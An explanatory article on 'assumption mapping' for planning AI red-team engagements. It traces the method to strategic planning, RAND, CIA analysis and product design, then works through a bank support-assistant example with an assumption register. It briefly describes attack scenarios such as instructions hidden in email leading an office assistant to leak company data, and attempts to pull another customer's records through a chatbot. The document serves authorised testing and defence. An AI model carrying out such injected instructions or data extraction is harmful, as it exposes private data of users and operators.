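# Assumption mapping before red-teaming an AI system

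## What assumption mapping is

Assumption mapping is a planning exercise that a team does before attacking an AI system on its owner's behalf. The members write down what they believe about the system, rate each belief by how much depends on it and how unsure they are of it, and check the risky beliefs first. Product planners use an exercise of the same name to test business ideas. The AI version comes from *Assumption Mapping*, an undated page on a practitioner's website, and takes 15 to 20 minutes.

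### Red-teaming an AI system

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The name comes from American military war games, in which "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recounts how cybersecurity specialists adopted the term for simulated break-ins to computer networks and AI testers then borrowed it from them. In a separate guide, CSET compares red-teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If they get in, the bank has a weakness to fix. A failed attempt is some evidence that the security works, but only against the kind of burglar the bank chose to imitate. For example, a team with lockpicks and rope tests the building, but not whether a persuasive stranger with personnel files could talk an employee into opening the door.

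Much of red-teaming a chatbot consists of sending messages designed to draw out something the owner does not want, such as private data or dangerous advice, then reading the replies, adjusting and trying again. A language model may give different answers to the same message, so the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) advises teams to decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack and how many times to repeat each attempt. It also warns that real attackers may succeed even where every attack in the exercise failed.

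An engagement is one bounded piece of this work, from agreeing the scope to the final report. The Japanese guide breaks the process into fifteen steps, including repairs afterwards, and the attacks begin only at the eighth. Engagements vary widely in size. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Software generated the attacks in 190 of them, usually with the help of another AI model, and people attacked the system in the other 38.

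Red-teamers come from many backgrounds. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the company's own staff, outside experts in fields such as law and medicine, academic groups, specialist firms, and members of the public competing for prizes. *Organization Matters* (2025) covers 17 people in or close to red-teaming work in China, including outsourced testers, engineers and product managers. Formal teams barely existed when Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. The interviewees had been attacking language models in the first weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and their employers included Microsoft, Google and a cannabis farm.

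### The target and its surroundings

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers employees' questions by searching internal documents. The target is the whole system under test: the language model, the search software, the documents and any tools the chatbot can use. A guardrail is anything meant to stop unwanted behaviour, such as a filter that blocks answers containing salary figures. The deployment context is everything that surrounds the model in use, including its users, data, tools, permissions and monitoring. For example, it could include the chatbot's access to the personnel folder and a weekly review of its logs by security staff.

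Many testers choose not to target the whole system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current work concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects what happens when models, users and environments interact. The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly says that a product built on another company's model can still be insecure, even though the supplier may have tested the model well.

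Teams learn about a target in two ways. Reconnaissance means reading documents, interviewing people and using the system as an ordinary user would, for example by asking the chatbot how many days of holiday a new employee gets and noting which documents it cites. Active probing means sending inputs designed to make the target fail, such as a question meant to get a salary figure past the filter. MITRE's *Reconnaissance*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses the word more broadly, for any passive or active gathering of information by an attacker. The narrower sense is more useful for planning because activities such as reading a manual don't damage the system or trigger alerts.

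### How much the team knows at the start

A red team has to make more assumptions when it knows less about the system. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access gives testers a full view of the system, including the model's numerical weights, and lets them retrain the model. The paper adds a fourth kind, "outside-the-box" access, to cover information about how the developer built and deployed the system, and this kind matters most for assumption mapping.

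*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. It then proposes three levels that combine these for outside evaluators of the most capable models. The system prompt in the table is the set of standing instructions an operator places before the user's messages.

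| Level | Access to the model | Information on deployment and safeguards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, with the option of switching filters off | System prompt, tools and permissions; list of safety measures; design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Grey-box, including retraining on the evaluators' own data | Also the configuration of tools and data access, and the settings that govern how the model picks its words | At least 20 business days |
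| 3 | White-box | Also the design of the software that lets the model act in steps, filter thresholds, and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Actual practice has not met the standard in the first row. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

"Black-box" is ambiguous. In the Japanese guide, it means that the attackers have no prior knowledge of the system's internal structure. At the first level in the table, it describes only what evaluators can do to the model, and they still receive the system prompt and a description of the filters. So two teams can both report black-box work even if one started with much more information about the system than the other.

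The security practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) said that red teams testing ordinary software almost always work with no information beyond the scope of the test. They overwhelmingly recommended that customers tell testers more, because it saves time and money and may let a test cover more of the system. An AI red team has the same reasons to ask the system's owner for information. A design document can save the team an afternoon of guessing, although the team still has to check that the running system matches it.

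The instructions given to attackers also matter. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model and method, changing only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. The attackers were language models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown, but people are probably affected too.

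### What counts as an assumption

An assumption is an unconfirmed statement about the target or the test that the plan relies on. For example, a team might build its plan around the statement "The filter checks the chatbot's answers as well as the employees' questions" without having checked whether it is true. Planning notes usually contain several other kinds of statement, and a team that confuses these with assumptions or with each other will try to test things that cannot be tested, or will report things it never saw.

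A threat model describes who might attack, with what means and what aims. In one of CSET's examples, an office assistant can read and send email and has access to private company data. Attackers who know a little about the assistant hide instructions where it will read them, hoping it will send them the data. In the threat model, the team chooses which danger to study and what counts as harm, and no experiment on the assistant could show that choice to be false. But the threat model can also contain assumptions that are easy to miss, such as that the assistant has permission to send email. If it turns out not to, the attackers can't get the data that way.

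The "starting hypotheses" that Ahmad and colleagues recommend for each area of testing are similar to the threat model. They cover what is at risk, for whom, and from whom or what. A team could work out all of that and still not know whether the filter checks the chatbot's answers.

A scope limit is a rule that the owner and the red team have agreed on, such as "no tests on real employees' records". The team follows it and has nothing to verify. But the belief that the test environment (the copy of the target and the surrounding network where the team works) contains no real records is an assumption. If it is false, people outside the test could get hurt.

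A finding is a documented result. OpenAI's red teamers usually record the input and output, the category of the problem, its risk level and the reasons for that rating. "The chatbot reveals salaries" is at best an assumption until such a record exists, even if the team is sure of it.

### The exercise step by step

The exercise appears on *Adversarial Design Thinking*, a site that adapts design methods to test AI systems. The site restricts its techniques to systems the tester owns or has explicit permission to test. Its text names no author, and the name Luis Ladino appears only in the web address.

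Ladino's form opens with four entries: the target, the goal of the attack, the time limit and the participants. One person can do the exercise alone, or a team of two to four can do it together; Ladino notes that teams bring more assumptions to the surface. The participants then list everything they are taking for granted, without filtering, under four headings:

- **Defences:** which guardrails exist, how they work and what triggers them. One of Ladino's sample entries is that content filtering covers both input and output.
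- **Capabilities:** what the target can and cannot do. A team might believe that the office chatbot can search documents but cannot change them.
- **Context:** what data the target can reach and where it runs. Ladino's entries include the belief that a company chatbot has access to confidential personnel documents.
- **Behaviour:** how the target will respond to particular inputs, for example that it will refuse direct questions about confidential topics.

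Next, the participants rate the importance and uncertainty of each assumption as high, medium or low. Importance is how much is lost if the assumption is false. Ladino tests this by asking whether the attack would then fail. Uncertainty is how unsure the team is that the assumption is true. The ratings place each assumption on a two-by-two grid.

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
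| **High importance** | Test later | Test first |
| **Low importance** | Ignore | Monitor |

For each assumption in the "test first" corner, participants write down a way to test it and leave space for the result. According to *Assumption Mapping*, the exercise produces an explicit list of assumptions, an order in which to test them, and clear next actions for reconnaissance or probing. The most obvious time to do it is at the start of an engagement, and the page lists three later times.

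Ladino also supplies a completed form. One person spends 20 minutes on a company chatbot much like the one described above, with the goal of extracting confidential information. The form lists eight assumptions, three of them in the "test first" corner. Testing confirms two of these and partly confirms the third. The most useful is that the chatbot fetches documents before any safety filter acts. In the test, the chatbot mentioned a salary review document by name but declined to elaborate, which showed that document names leak even when their contents do not. Ladino gives no date or company for this case, so it illustrates how to fill in the form but is not evidence that the form helps.

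### How widely the method is documented

Assumption mapping for AI red teaming is thinly documented under that name. Three web searches and one search of a preprint archive turned up no second description of it and no report of a team using it. These searches cannot rule out private use, and Feffer and colleagues found that some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions. They sorted the instructions they could obtain along thirteen dimensions, from length to incentives, none of which concerns what the testers believed about the target before they started. This is weak evidence that teams don't map assumptions, because a team could keep such a list without putting it in its instructions. It does suggest that the practice is not a standard part of the published record.

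Official guidance includes similar steps but not the exercise itself. The Japan AI Safety Institute has teams study the target's configuration and patterns of use before they write any attack scenarios. Ahmad and colleagues have the organisers ask what open questions they have about the model or system when they choose the red team. An open question is something the team knows it does not know, whereas Ladino's exercise looks for beliefs that nobody on the team has thought to question. That is a better reason to take the exercise seriously than the one given on the page, which is the much bolder claim that most failed engagements fail because of "untested assumptions, not weak techniques". The page cites no cases or figures for this.

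The name has been used longer outside AI, and sources disagree about who originated it. Ladino credits Alexander Osterwalder and his company Strategyzer, while The Uncertainty Project's *Assumptions Mapping* credits Jeff Gothelf and Josh Seiden, with later refinements by David Bland.

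## Where the method comes from

The name traces back to Gothelf and Seiden, but business strategists were already sorting assumptions on a grid of importance and certainty by about 1981. Researchers working for the US Army and analysts at the CIA also built methods for finding the beliefs that a plan or judgement depends on. These methods are ancestors only in a loose sense, since the product designers may have arrived at their grid independently.

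### Rival groups in business strategy

Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and Jim Emshoff developed strategic assumption surfacing and testing in the United States. They meant it for problems where people favour different policies because they start from conflicting beliefs. *Assumptional Analysis*, a 1979 paper in *Management Science*, sets out a procedure for uncovering such beliefs, working out their effects and challenging them. It builds on earlier work by Mason and the philosopher C. West Churchman, who proposed a "dialectical" approach to planning, which sets opposed positions against each other.

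*Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, a guide from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, divides the method into five phases. In the first, the organisers form groups of six to eight people from across the company. The members of each group should get on well, but the groups should differ as much as possible in knowledge and outlook, and each should start from a different policy. If the company is reviewing its prices, for example, one group might start from the case for raising them and another from the case for cutting them.

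In the second phase, each group meets separately and lists the assumptions behind its view of the issue. A group can begin by naming everyone with a stake in the decision, such as customers, suppliers and competitors, and then asking what it takes for granted about each.

In the third phase, each group debates its assumptions. Members ask whether the opposite of each assumption, if true, would significantly affect the issue. If not, they drop the assumption. A group discussing a price rise would keep "Customers will accept a five per cent rise" because the case for raising prices depends on it, but would probably drop "The head office will stay where it is." The group then ranks the remaining assumptions by importance and plots them on a grid of importance against certainty. A group that wants more precise rankings can have each member compare the assumptions two at a time, then calculate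 numerical weights from the combined answers.

Assumptions that are important and certain become the "bedrock" of the policy. Important but uncertain ones may need research, and the group may well drop the rest.

In the fourth phase, a spokesperson for each group presents its grid and bedrock assumptions to the others, who may ask only clarifying questions until every group has finished. The groups then debate all the assumptions together. They adopt the ones they agree on as premises and keep arguing about the rest, sometimes rewording them until everyone can accept them.

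The last phase deals with whatever is still in dispute. Anyone can propose an assumption that would settle a dispute, and if the participants can't agree on one, the dispute becomes an issue to investigate further. They examine the data behind each key assumption and the beliefs that connect the data to the claim. They record the results in a "planning book" that lists the most critical issues, what the company currently knows about each, and what it is doing to find out more. When they have to decide, they hold one more debate using the new information and choose a policy.

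The grid's date of about 1981 is an inference. The Institute for Manufacturing cites only Mason and Mitroff's 1981 book, *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions*, and its description of the grid presumably follows that book.

The grid is the part most like Ladino's exercise, but the method relies more on the rival groups. Its first principle is that "the best way to test an assumption is to oppose it". Even a group that is certain of its bedrock assumptions has to defend them to people who began from a different policy.

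### Planning for an army thirty years ahead

The method's second source is RAND, a non-profit American research institution. Its work on the Army's long-range planning dates back to 1987, according to Dewar, Isaacson and Leed's *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*. The Army wanted to know how it might have to fight up to thirty years later, and its planners had been extending current trends into the future. That worked poorly once the future became very uncertain, as it did when the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the alternative of taking an existing plan and looking for the assumptions in it that could fail.

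They define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true. For example, some people would call "The Russian army will be the most significant military threat to the United States" a fact and others a judgement, but for planning purposes it is an assumption either way.

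The first step is to find the important assumptions. An assumption is important if negating it would significantly change the plan. The Army's assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because its concept would not work without it. The assumption that it would fight alongside other nations' forces was not important in this sense, even though the Army had spent a great deal of effort and money preparing to do so, because its operations would stay the same if it fought alone.

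The RAND team looked for these assumptions by reading a draft of the Army's future doctrine and interviewing its writers. Together they agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit in the documents and eight implicit. Dewar and colleagues print nine of the 23 as examples and remark that only the implicit ones among the nine were arguably important. This is one case, and the people who judged importance had also invented the method, but it illustrates well why a team should look beyond the assumptions its plan lists.

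The second step is to find which important assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. Planners need only recognise that the event could happen, not predict it. For the Army study, RAND asked 16 people, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years. They had to guess the Army's new role, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed what they thought might have changed. For example, someone who asks whether there have been breakthroughs in weapons technology has identified a way today's long-range weapons could stop being effective. Fourteen people completed all three rounds, and the researchers then matched the questions to the assumptions that such changes would threaten.

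Dewar and colleagues wanted different people for the two steps. Finding an organisation's assumptions takes detailed knowledge of the organisation, but outsiders may be better at imagining how the world could change around it.

Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing". The new term avoids the confusion over fighting alongside allies, which mattered a great deal to the Army even though this part of the plan did not depend on it.

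### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

The remaining three steps address assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Dewar illustrates them with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio.

A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is failing or has become dangerously weak. The dinner plan relies on good weather, so a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost, and the planner may decide to move indoors. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake, but finding one is often difficult. The RAND team considered a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, but could not find a single event that would clearly show this had happened. One peacekeeping mission would be weak evidence, and even several might not be conclusive.

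Dewar and colleagues also give an example from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an enormous gas platform in the North Atlantic. The project relied on gas prices staying high, but prices could fall if better relations with the Soviet Union opened Europe to more Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore worked out what kind of reform would have to come first and who might lead it. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

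A shaping action is something planners do to influence whether an assumption holds. A hedging action prepares them for the assumption to fail. If a plan depends on an unreliable car, repairing it is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. Hedging usually takes more thought, because planners have to imagine that the assumption has failed, plan again from there, and then work out what they could do today to make that situation easier.

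Dewar calls the method a "post-planning" tool because it starts from an existing plan. He also thinks it adds little when the world is fairly stable, since few assumptions are likely to fail then.

### The key assumptions check in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem, except that they defend a judgement instead of a plan. *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes an early approach by Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA manager who worked on arms control. He called the assumptions underlying an argument its "linchpins" and wanted analysts to spell them out.

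The technique now goes by the name of the key assumptions check, and its standard description is in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 45-page manual from March 2009. The manual is for people who have to judge what foreign governments and groups intend from incomplete and ambiguous information, often while the subjects are trying to conceal it. *A Tradecraft Primer* contains twelve techniques, some for challenging judgements and others for stimulating ideas or handling uncertainty. A key assumption is anything that analysts have accepted as true and that forms the basis of their assessment, often without their being aware of it. The check has four steps, which an online summary called *Key Assumptions Check* also sets out:

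1. Write down the current judgement where everyone can see it.
2. List all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for the judgement to be valid.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Cut the list down to the premises the judgement cannot do without, and consider what would show them to be false.

Suppose analysts have concluded that a country won't attack its neighbour this year. They might be assuming, without saying so, that it would have to call up its reserves first, which satellites would reveal. Someone could then ask whether the country might attack with the forces it already has. MacDonald (2017), in *Key Assumptions Check*, likewise recommends that research projects in general start from a provisional answer and work backwards to what it requires.

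The check is most useful at the beginning of a project, but analysts can also use it before they finalise a judgement, or when a group has worked on an issue so long that its views may have become fixed. Ladino's *Assumption Mapping* ties later uses more closely to results, suggesting that teams repeat the exercise when an attack isn't working, when they move from reconnaissance to active probing, and after an attack has failed.

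The four steps do not include a grid or any rating of one assumption against another. A later version in IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which cites a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, comes closer to a grid. In that version, the group should include outsiders and sort its assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

This technique had also reached red teams before Ladino adapted the designers' exercise. The US Army's *RT Handbook v6* lists a "Key Assumption Check" among its techniques and includes questions for red teams to ask about assumptions. Army red teams criticise their own side's plans and don't break into anything. Still, Ladino could have taken the idea from this older tradition of red-teaming, but took it from product design.

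### Product design and the question of credit

David Bland, who advises companies on new products, noticed that teams eager to run experiments often ran the wrong ones. They put up web pages to measure interest, or interviewed customers, while ignoring the riskiest beliefs in their strategy. *How assumptions mapping can focus your teams on running experiments that matter* (Bland, 2020) describes an exercise for finding those beliefs first.

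The team asks what would have to be true for the idea to work. Members write each answer on a sticky note, beginning with "We believe that…". For an office chatbot, one note might read "We believe that companies will let it search their personnel files". Bland says the wording helps people accept that they might be wrong. The colour of each note shows whether it concerns desirability (do customers want it?), feasibility (can the company deliver it at scale?) or viability (will it make enough money?). Bland adds a fourth heading, adaptability (can the idea survive in a changing environment?). The notes can be rough at first, but the team is aiming for hypotheses, which he defines as assumptions that are "testable, precise and discrete".

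The team then places the notes on a grid. One axis runs from unimportant to important, and an assumption is important if the business idea would fail if it were false. The other runs from "have evidence" to "no evidence". After the first few notes, people can place each new one by asking whether it is more or less important than its neighbours and whether they have more or less evidence for it. The team's next experiments should test the assumptions that are important and lack evidence.

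Bland settled on evidence after running the exercise with hundreds of teams. He wanted a note's position to depend on what the team had observed, not on who was loudest or had the highest salary.

Ladino probably credited Osterwalder and his company, Strategyzer, because Bland's article appeared on Strategyzer's website and is an extract from *Testing Business Ideas*, which Bland wrote with Osterwalder. But Bland says in the article that he was introduced to this way of mapping risk while working with Gothelf and Seiden, who wrote *Lean UX*, and The Uncertainty Project's account agrees. Another guide for product teams, Barking Iguana's *The Workshop* (2026), credits Bland only with making the exercise popular. Bland most likely got the idea from Gothelf and Seiden, refined it, and reached a wide audience through his work with Osterwalder. He does not say whether Gothelf and Seiden invented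 it, and Mason, Mitroff and Emshoff's grid is older than all of their work.

### What the red-team version changes

The table compares the four older methods with Ladino's.

| Method | Who takes part | An assumption matters if… | Second rating | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic assumption surfacing and testing | Several groups with opposed starting points | its opposite would have a significant bearing on the issue | Certainty | Debate between groups, research, a final judgement |
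| Assumption-Based Planning | Planners, with outsiders to imagine changes | its negation would significantly change the plan | Vulnerability to plausible events | Signposts, shaping actions, hedging actions |
| Key assumptions check | Analysts, joined by outsiders in a later version | the judgement cannot stand without it | None in the 2009 steps | Challenge each premise and shorten the list |
| Assumptions mapping in product design | A product team | the business idea would fail if it were false | Evidence | Experiments on the riskiest |
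| Assumption mapping for red teams | One person, or a team of two to four | the attack would fail if it were false | Uncertainty | Tests in order of priority |

The third column hardly varies, because in every method people imagine that the assumption is false and ask what would follow. Ladino's question is the narrowest because it covers only whether the attack would fail, and some false assumptions make an attack easier. Suppose a team believes that a filter checks the office chatbot's answers, but there is no filter. The attack wouldn't fail, so the assumption is unimportant if Ladino's question is read literally. But the team would change its plan, so the assumption is important by RAND's definition. Ladino's sample form lists a very similar belief as highly important, so Ladino seems to use RAND's broader question in practice.

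The second rating differs much more. Ladino's form measures uncertainty by asking people whether they are guessing or confident. Suppose two red-teamers are confident about the filter because the last three chatbots they attacked all had one. On Bland's grid, they would have to admit that they have no evidence about this chatbot, so they would test the assumption first. On Ladino's form, they could honestly record low uncertainty and leave it for later. A confident mistake about something important may therefore go untested until it has already wasted much of the engagement.

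Mason, Mitroff and Emshoff's groups also rated certainty, which is close to what Ladino's participants rate, but they then had to face other groups who might not share that certainty. Bland's teams don't face other groups, but they must point to evidence. Ladino's version requires neither, and in the worked example one person makes every rating alone. Members of a small team with the same background may share a false belief, and then nobody will object when it goes into the wrong corner of the grid.

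A red team can reasonably leave out the rival groups, because a company choosing its strategy has time and people for several meetings of several groups, while a red team with two days and three members doesn't. Dewar offers a quicker substitute, in which the planners show their list to someone who was not involved and say, "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." He reports that this reveals some of the most critical implicit assumptions, because the newcomer mentions something that seems obvious but is not on the list. For a red team, the newcomer could be a colleague from another engagement, and the conversation might take ten minutes.

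Ladino's form also has no place for signposts or hedging actions. This matters less for a short engagement, because many of a red team's assumptions are about how the target works now, and the team can test them. It matters more for assumptions that could become false during the engagement. For example, a team with two weeks to attack the office chatbot may assume that the supplier won't replace the underlying model in that time. A test on the first day can't confirm this. The team could watch the version number in the logs (a signpost), ask the owner to keep the same version (a shaping action), and reserve a day to repeat its main tests (a hedging action). If it does none of these, it might unknowingly combine results from two different models in its report.

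## Finding, wording and recording assumptions

In this invented example, a bank runs a support assistant that answers customers' questions on its website. The assistant is a language model connected to an account tool, which looks up a customer's balance and recent payments. The bank asks a red team to find out whether one customer can obtain another's records, and gives the team a test copy stocked with made-up customers. The team drafts a short plan in which a tester logs in as one made-up customer, asks for that customer's balance, and then tries to get the assistant to look up a second customer.

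The plan relies on at least eight assumptions, and the team has written down none of them.

### Bringing hidden assumptions out

The team can start from the plan and work backwards, asking what must be true for each step to work. The last step works only if the account tool accepts a customer number typed in the chat. If the tool takes the number from the customer's login instead, typing a different one changes nothing. The step also requires the assistant to use the tool a second time, and the tester will see the result only if no separate filter removes account data from answers.

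Working backwards is good at finding assumptions about things the plan mentions and much worse at finding the rest. In Dewar's romantic dinner plan, the planner will probably think about the table and the weather, but may never ask whether the guest can eat the seafood on the menu.

Planning can also create new assumptions. In another of Dewar's examples, a company responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factory in a novel way. The cost strains its finances, so the company now needs interest rates to stay stable for three years, which it hadn't originally worried about. A red team's plans can similarly affect its assumptions. One sample entry in *Assumption Mapping* is that limits on the number of messages won't affect someone testing by hand. A team that later decides to send messages with software has to revisit that entry.

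Team members should write their lists alone before they discuss them. Once someone reads a list aloud, the others tend to comment on it and forget what they were going to say. Separate lists also expose disagreements that conversation can hide. At the bank, two testers might agree in a meeting that the system refuses requests for other people's data, while their lists would show that one thinks the model itself refuses and the other thinks a filter in front of the model blocks the requests.

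An outsider can find assumptions that the whole team has missed. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans seemed to depend on the economy continuing to boom. When his group pointed this out in late 2000, the head of planning was surprised but agreed that it would be prudent to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished considering one. Dewar says that his method typically reveals one or two hidden assumptions of this importance, although he is judging his own method. The bank's red team could show its plan to a colleague who has just tested a different assistant. The colleague might ask whether customers can upload documents, and the team would realise it had assumed that the assistant reads only documents written by bank staff.

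Finally, the team can imagine that the engagement has failed and explain why. Project managers call this a "premortem", and psychologists have studied whether it helps people think of reasons. It is worth imagining more than one kind of failure. For example, real customers' records might turn up in the red team's logs because the test copy was connected to the live system. Or the team might report that it could not obtain anyone's records, and a week later a customer does so on the live service, perhaps in a language the team never tried. Working backwards from the plan would probably miss these failures, because the report can be wrong even if every step goes smoothly.

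The team now has this list:

| | Assumption | Category | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The test copy is cut off from live records and the outside network | Test environment | Imagining failure |
| A2 | The account tool accepts a customer number typed in the chat | Capability | Working back from the plan |
| A3 | No separate filter removes account data from answers | Guardrail | Working back from the plan |
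| A4 | Refusals come from the model, not from a filter in front of it | Guardrail | Writing alone |
| A5 | The assistant can call the tool more than once | Capability | Working back from the plan |
| A6 | The assistant reads only documents written by bank staff | Deployment context | Asking an outsider |
| A7 | The test copy matches the live service | Test environment | Imagining failure |
| A8 | Guardrails work equally well in every supported language | Guardrail | Imagining failure |

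The categories differ slightly from Ladino's four headings, which have no obvious place for A1 or A7. A1 is also a precondition, meaning the team must confirm it before running any test, because testing could harm people outside the test if A1 is false.

### Wording an assumption

The entries in the list are shorthand, so before testing one, the team should rewrite it as a single claim that could turn out to be false, and include a version and a date.

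An entry with two claims can be half true. If the team tests Ladino's "Content filtering happens on both input and output" and finds a filter on the output but none on the input, it can't mark the entry true or false. A1 has the same fault and needs two lines, because the test copy could be cut off from customers' records and still reach the internet.

Some entries can't be false. Ladino's completed form includes "Error messages might leak information about what documents exist", which stays true whatever the messages turn out to contain. Questions cause a similar problem. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists ten assumptions behind tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models and words each one as a question, such as "Do evaluators adequately elicit model capabilities?" A team can't test that until it decides what "adequately" means, which, according to the paper, depends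 on the danger. For misuse, it might be enough for evaluators to have more access to the model than malicious users would. For a model acting on its own, evaluators have to get close to the limit of what it can do.

The version and date matter because AI systems change. Microsoft's *Rules of Engagement* forbids the people who requested a security review from changing the running application during the test, since a change could break an attack that would have worked. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may not be able to promise that the model won't change. If the team records a version with each assumption, it can at least tell which results a change has put in doubt.

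Microsoft's rules also tell the application's owners to turn off automatic blocking by web firewalls, because it slows the tester down. This is sensible, but it makes the tested system differ from the one customers use. If the bank did the same, A7 would be false from the first day, and the team should reword it to say the test copy matches the live service except for the firewall.

Two of Ladino's entries show how the rules work together. The second has been adapted to the bank.

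| Vague entry | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|
| "Error messages might leak information about what documents exist" | On 5 October 2026, version 2.1 of the chatbot gives one error message for a document the user may not open and a different one for a document that does not exist |
| "Non-English languages have the same safety training" | On 5 October 2026, version 4.2 of the bank's assistant refuses at least as many of the same 50 requests for another customer's records in Spanish as in English |

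The second rewrite also replaces a claim about the model's training, which the testers can't see, with a claim about something they can count. It covers only one language, so the team would need a line for each of the others.

Careful wording takes time, so a team that insists on it from the start will probably write down fewer assumptions. It is better to collect rough notes first and rewrite only the ones that look important.

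### The assumption register

The register is the written table of assumptions. It expands Ladino's form to ten fields, each of which guards against a particular mistake.

| Field | What goes in it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | One claim, with a version and a date | Disputes afterwards about what the team believed |
| Category | Guardrail, capability, deployment context or test environment | Leaving out a whole area without noticing |
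| Ground | Developer's statement, document, observation or guess | Treating a guess as a fact because people have repeated it |
| Probability | How likely the team thinks the statement is to be true | Using words like "probably" that two people understand differently |
| Loss if false | What would happen to the plan, and to anyone outside it | Checking things that would change nothing |
| Test | The check, and which results would count for and against | Deciding after the fact that any result is a confirmation |
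| Cost | The time, money and access the check needs | Letting one long check crowd out several short ones |
| Owner | The person who has to get the answer | Everyone thinking that someone else is doing it |
| Result | What the tester saw, followed by the verdict | Writing "confirmed" with nothing to support it |
| Date | When the tester did the check | Relying on an answer about a version that no longer exists |

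The ground is the most important addition because, like the evidence axis on Bland's grid, it shows when a confident assumption is only a guess. "Developer's statement" needs its own label because a developer can be honest and still be wrong about what is running.

The result field should contain the observation as well as the verdict, as the salary document in Ladino's completed form shows. The form marks as "confirmed" that the chatbot fetches documents before any safety filter acts. But the reply shows only that the search came before the refusal, and a filter might have examined the question first and let it through. A reader can see that the verdict is too strong only because Ladino wrote down what the chatbot did.

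Here is how the bank's red team might fill in the register for the first half of A1 and for A2. The team will estimate probabilities and costs when it ranks the whole list.

| Field | A1, live records | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | On 5 October 2026, the test copy of version 4.2 has no connection to live customer records | On 5 October 2026, the account tool in version 4.2 looks up the customer number typed in the chat |
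| Category | Test environment | Capability |
| Ground | Developer's statement: the bank's project manager said so in the first meeting | Guess: the design document lists a customer number as an input but not where it comes from |
| Probability | To be estimated | To be estimated |
| Loss if false | The team could expose real people's records | The main attack fails and the team needs another plan |
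| Test | A bank engineer shows the team the connection settings and a blocked connection to the live database. Any route to live records counts against | Ask the tool's developer where the number comes from, and check the answer in the code. A number taken only from the login counts against |
| Cost | To be estimated | To be estimated |
| Owner | The bank's head of infrastructure | The tester who will run the main attack |
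| Result | Open; no other test may start | Open |
| Date | – | – |

Neither check requires an attack. Checking A2 might take one email and a look at a few lines of code, whereas a team that skipped the check could spend a day typing customer numbers into a chat window where they have no effect.

### Assumptions in the rules of engagement

Professional testers of ordinary computer systems already write some assumptions down, usually in the rules of engagement, a document in which the testers and the system's owner agree on what the testers may do. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a template for this document.

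Part 1.3 of the template, "Assumptions and Limitations", is for assumptions that the testers or the organisation make about any aspect of the test. One of the two examples is that someone has installed appropriate safeguards on the test systems. A1 would fit there. The two sentences of instructions include no request for grounds, ratings or checks, so the bank could write only "The test environment is isolated".

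Other parts of the template make up for some of this. The testers and the owner write what the guide calls an "exclude list" of systems that nobody may test, and set criteria for halting the work. At the end, at least the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign to confirm that they understand the scope and boundaries. A manager who has to sign may well ask an engineer whether the test copy is isolated, but the template doesn't require this.

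The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* recommends a meeting with the customer "to validate assumptions", beginning with exactly which network addresses are in scope. This checks what the two sides have agreed, but a customer can confirm that an address is in scope without knowing what is running there.

Scarfone and colleagues also recommend logging what the testers do. A log kept by hand should record at least the date and time, the tester's name, the testing and target machines, the tool, the command and any comments. One use of the log is to distinguish the testers' actions from those of a real attacker. The register's result field can point to the relevant log entry. The register needs the same protection as the log, because a thief could learn from it which guardrails the team has found and which it thinks are missing. The guide recommends encrypting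 such data and limiting who can see it.

### Facts that METR asks developers to confirm

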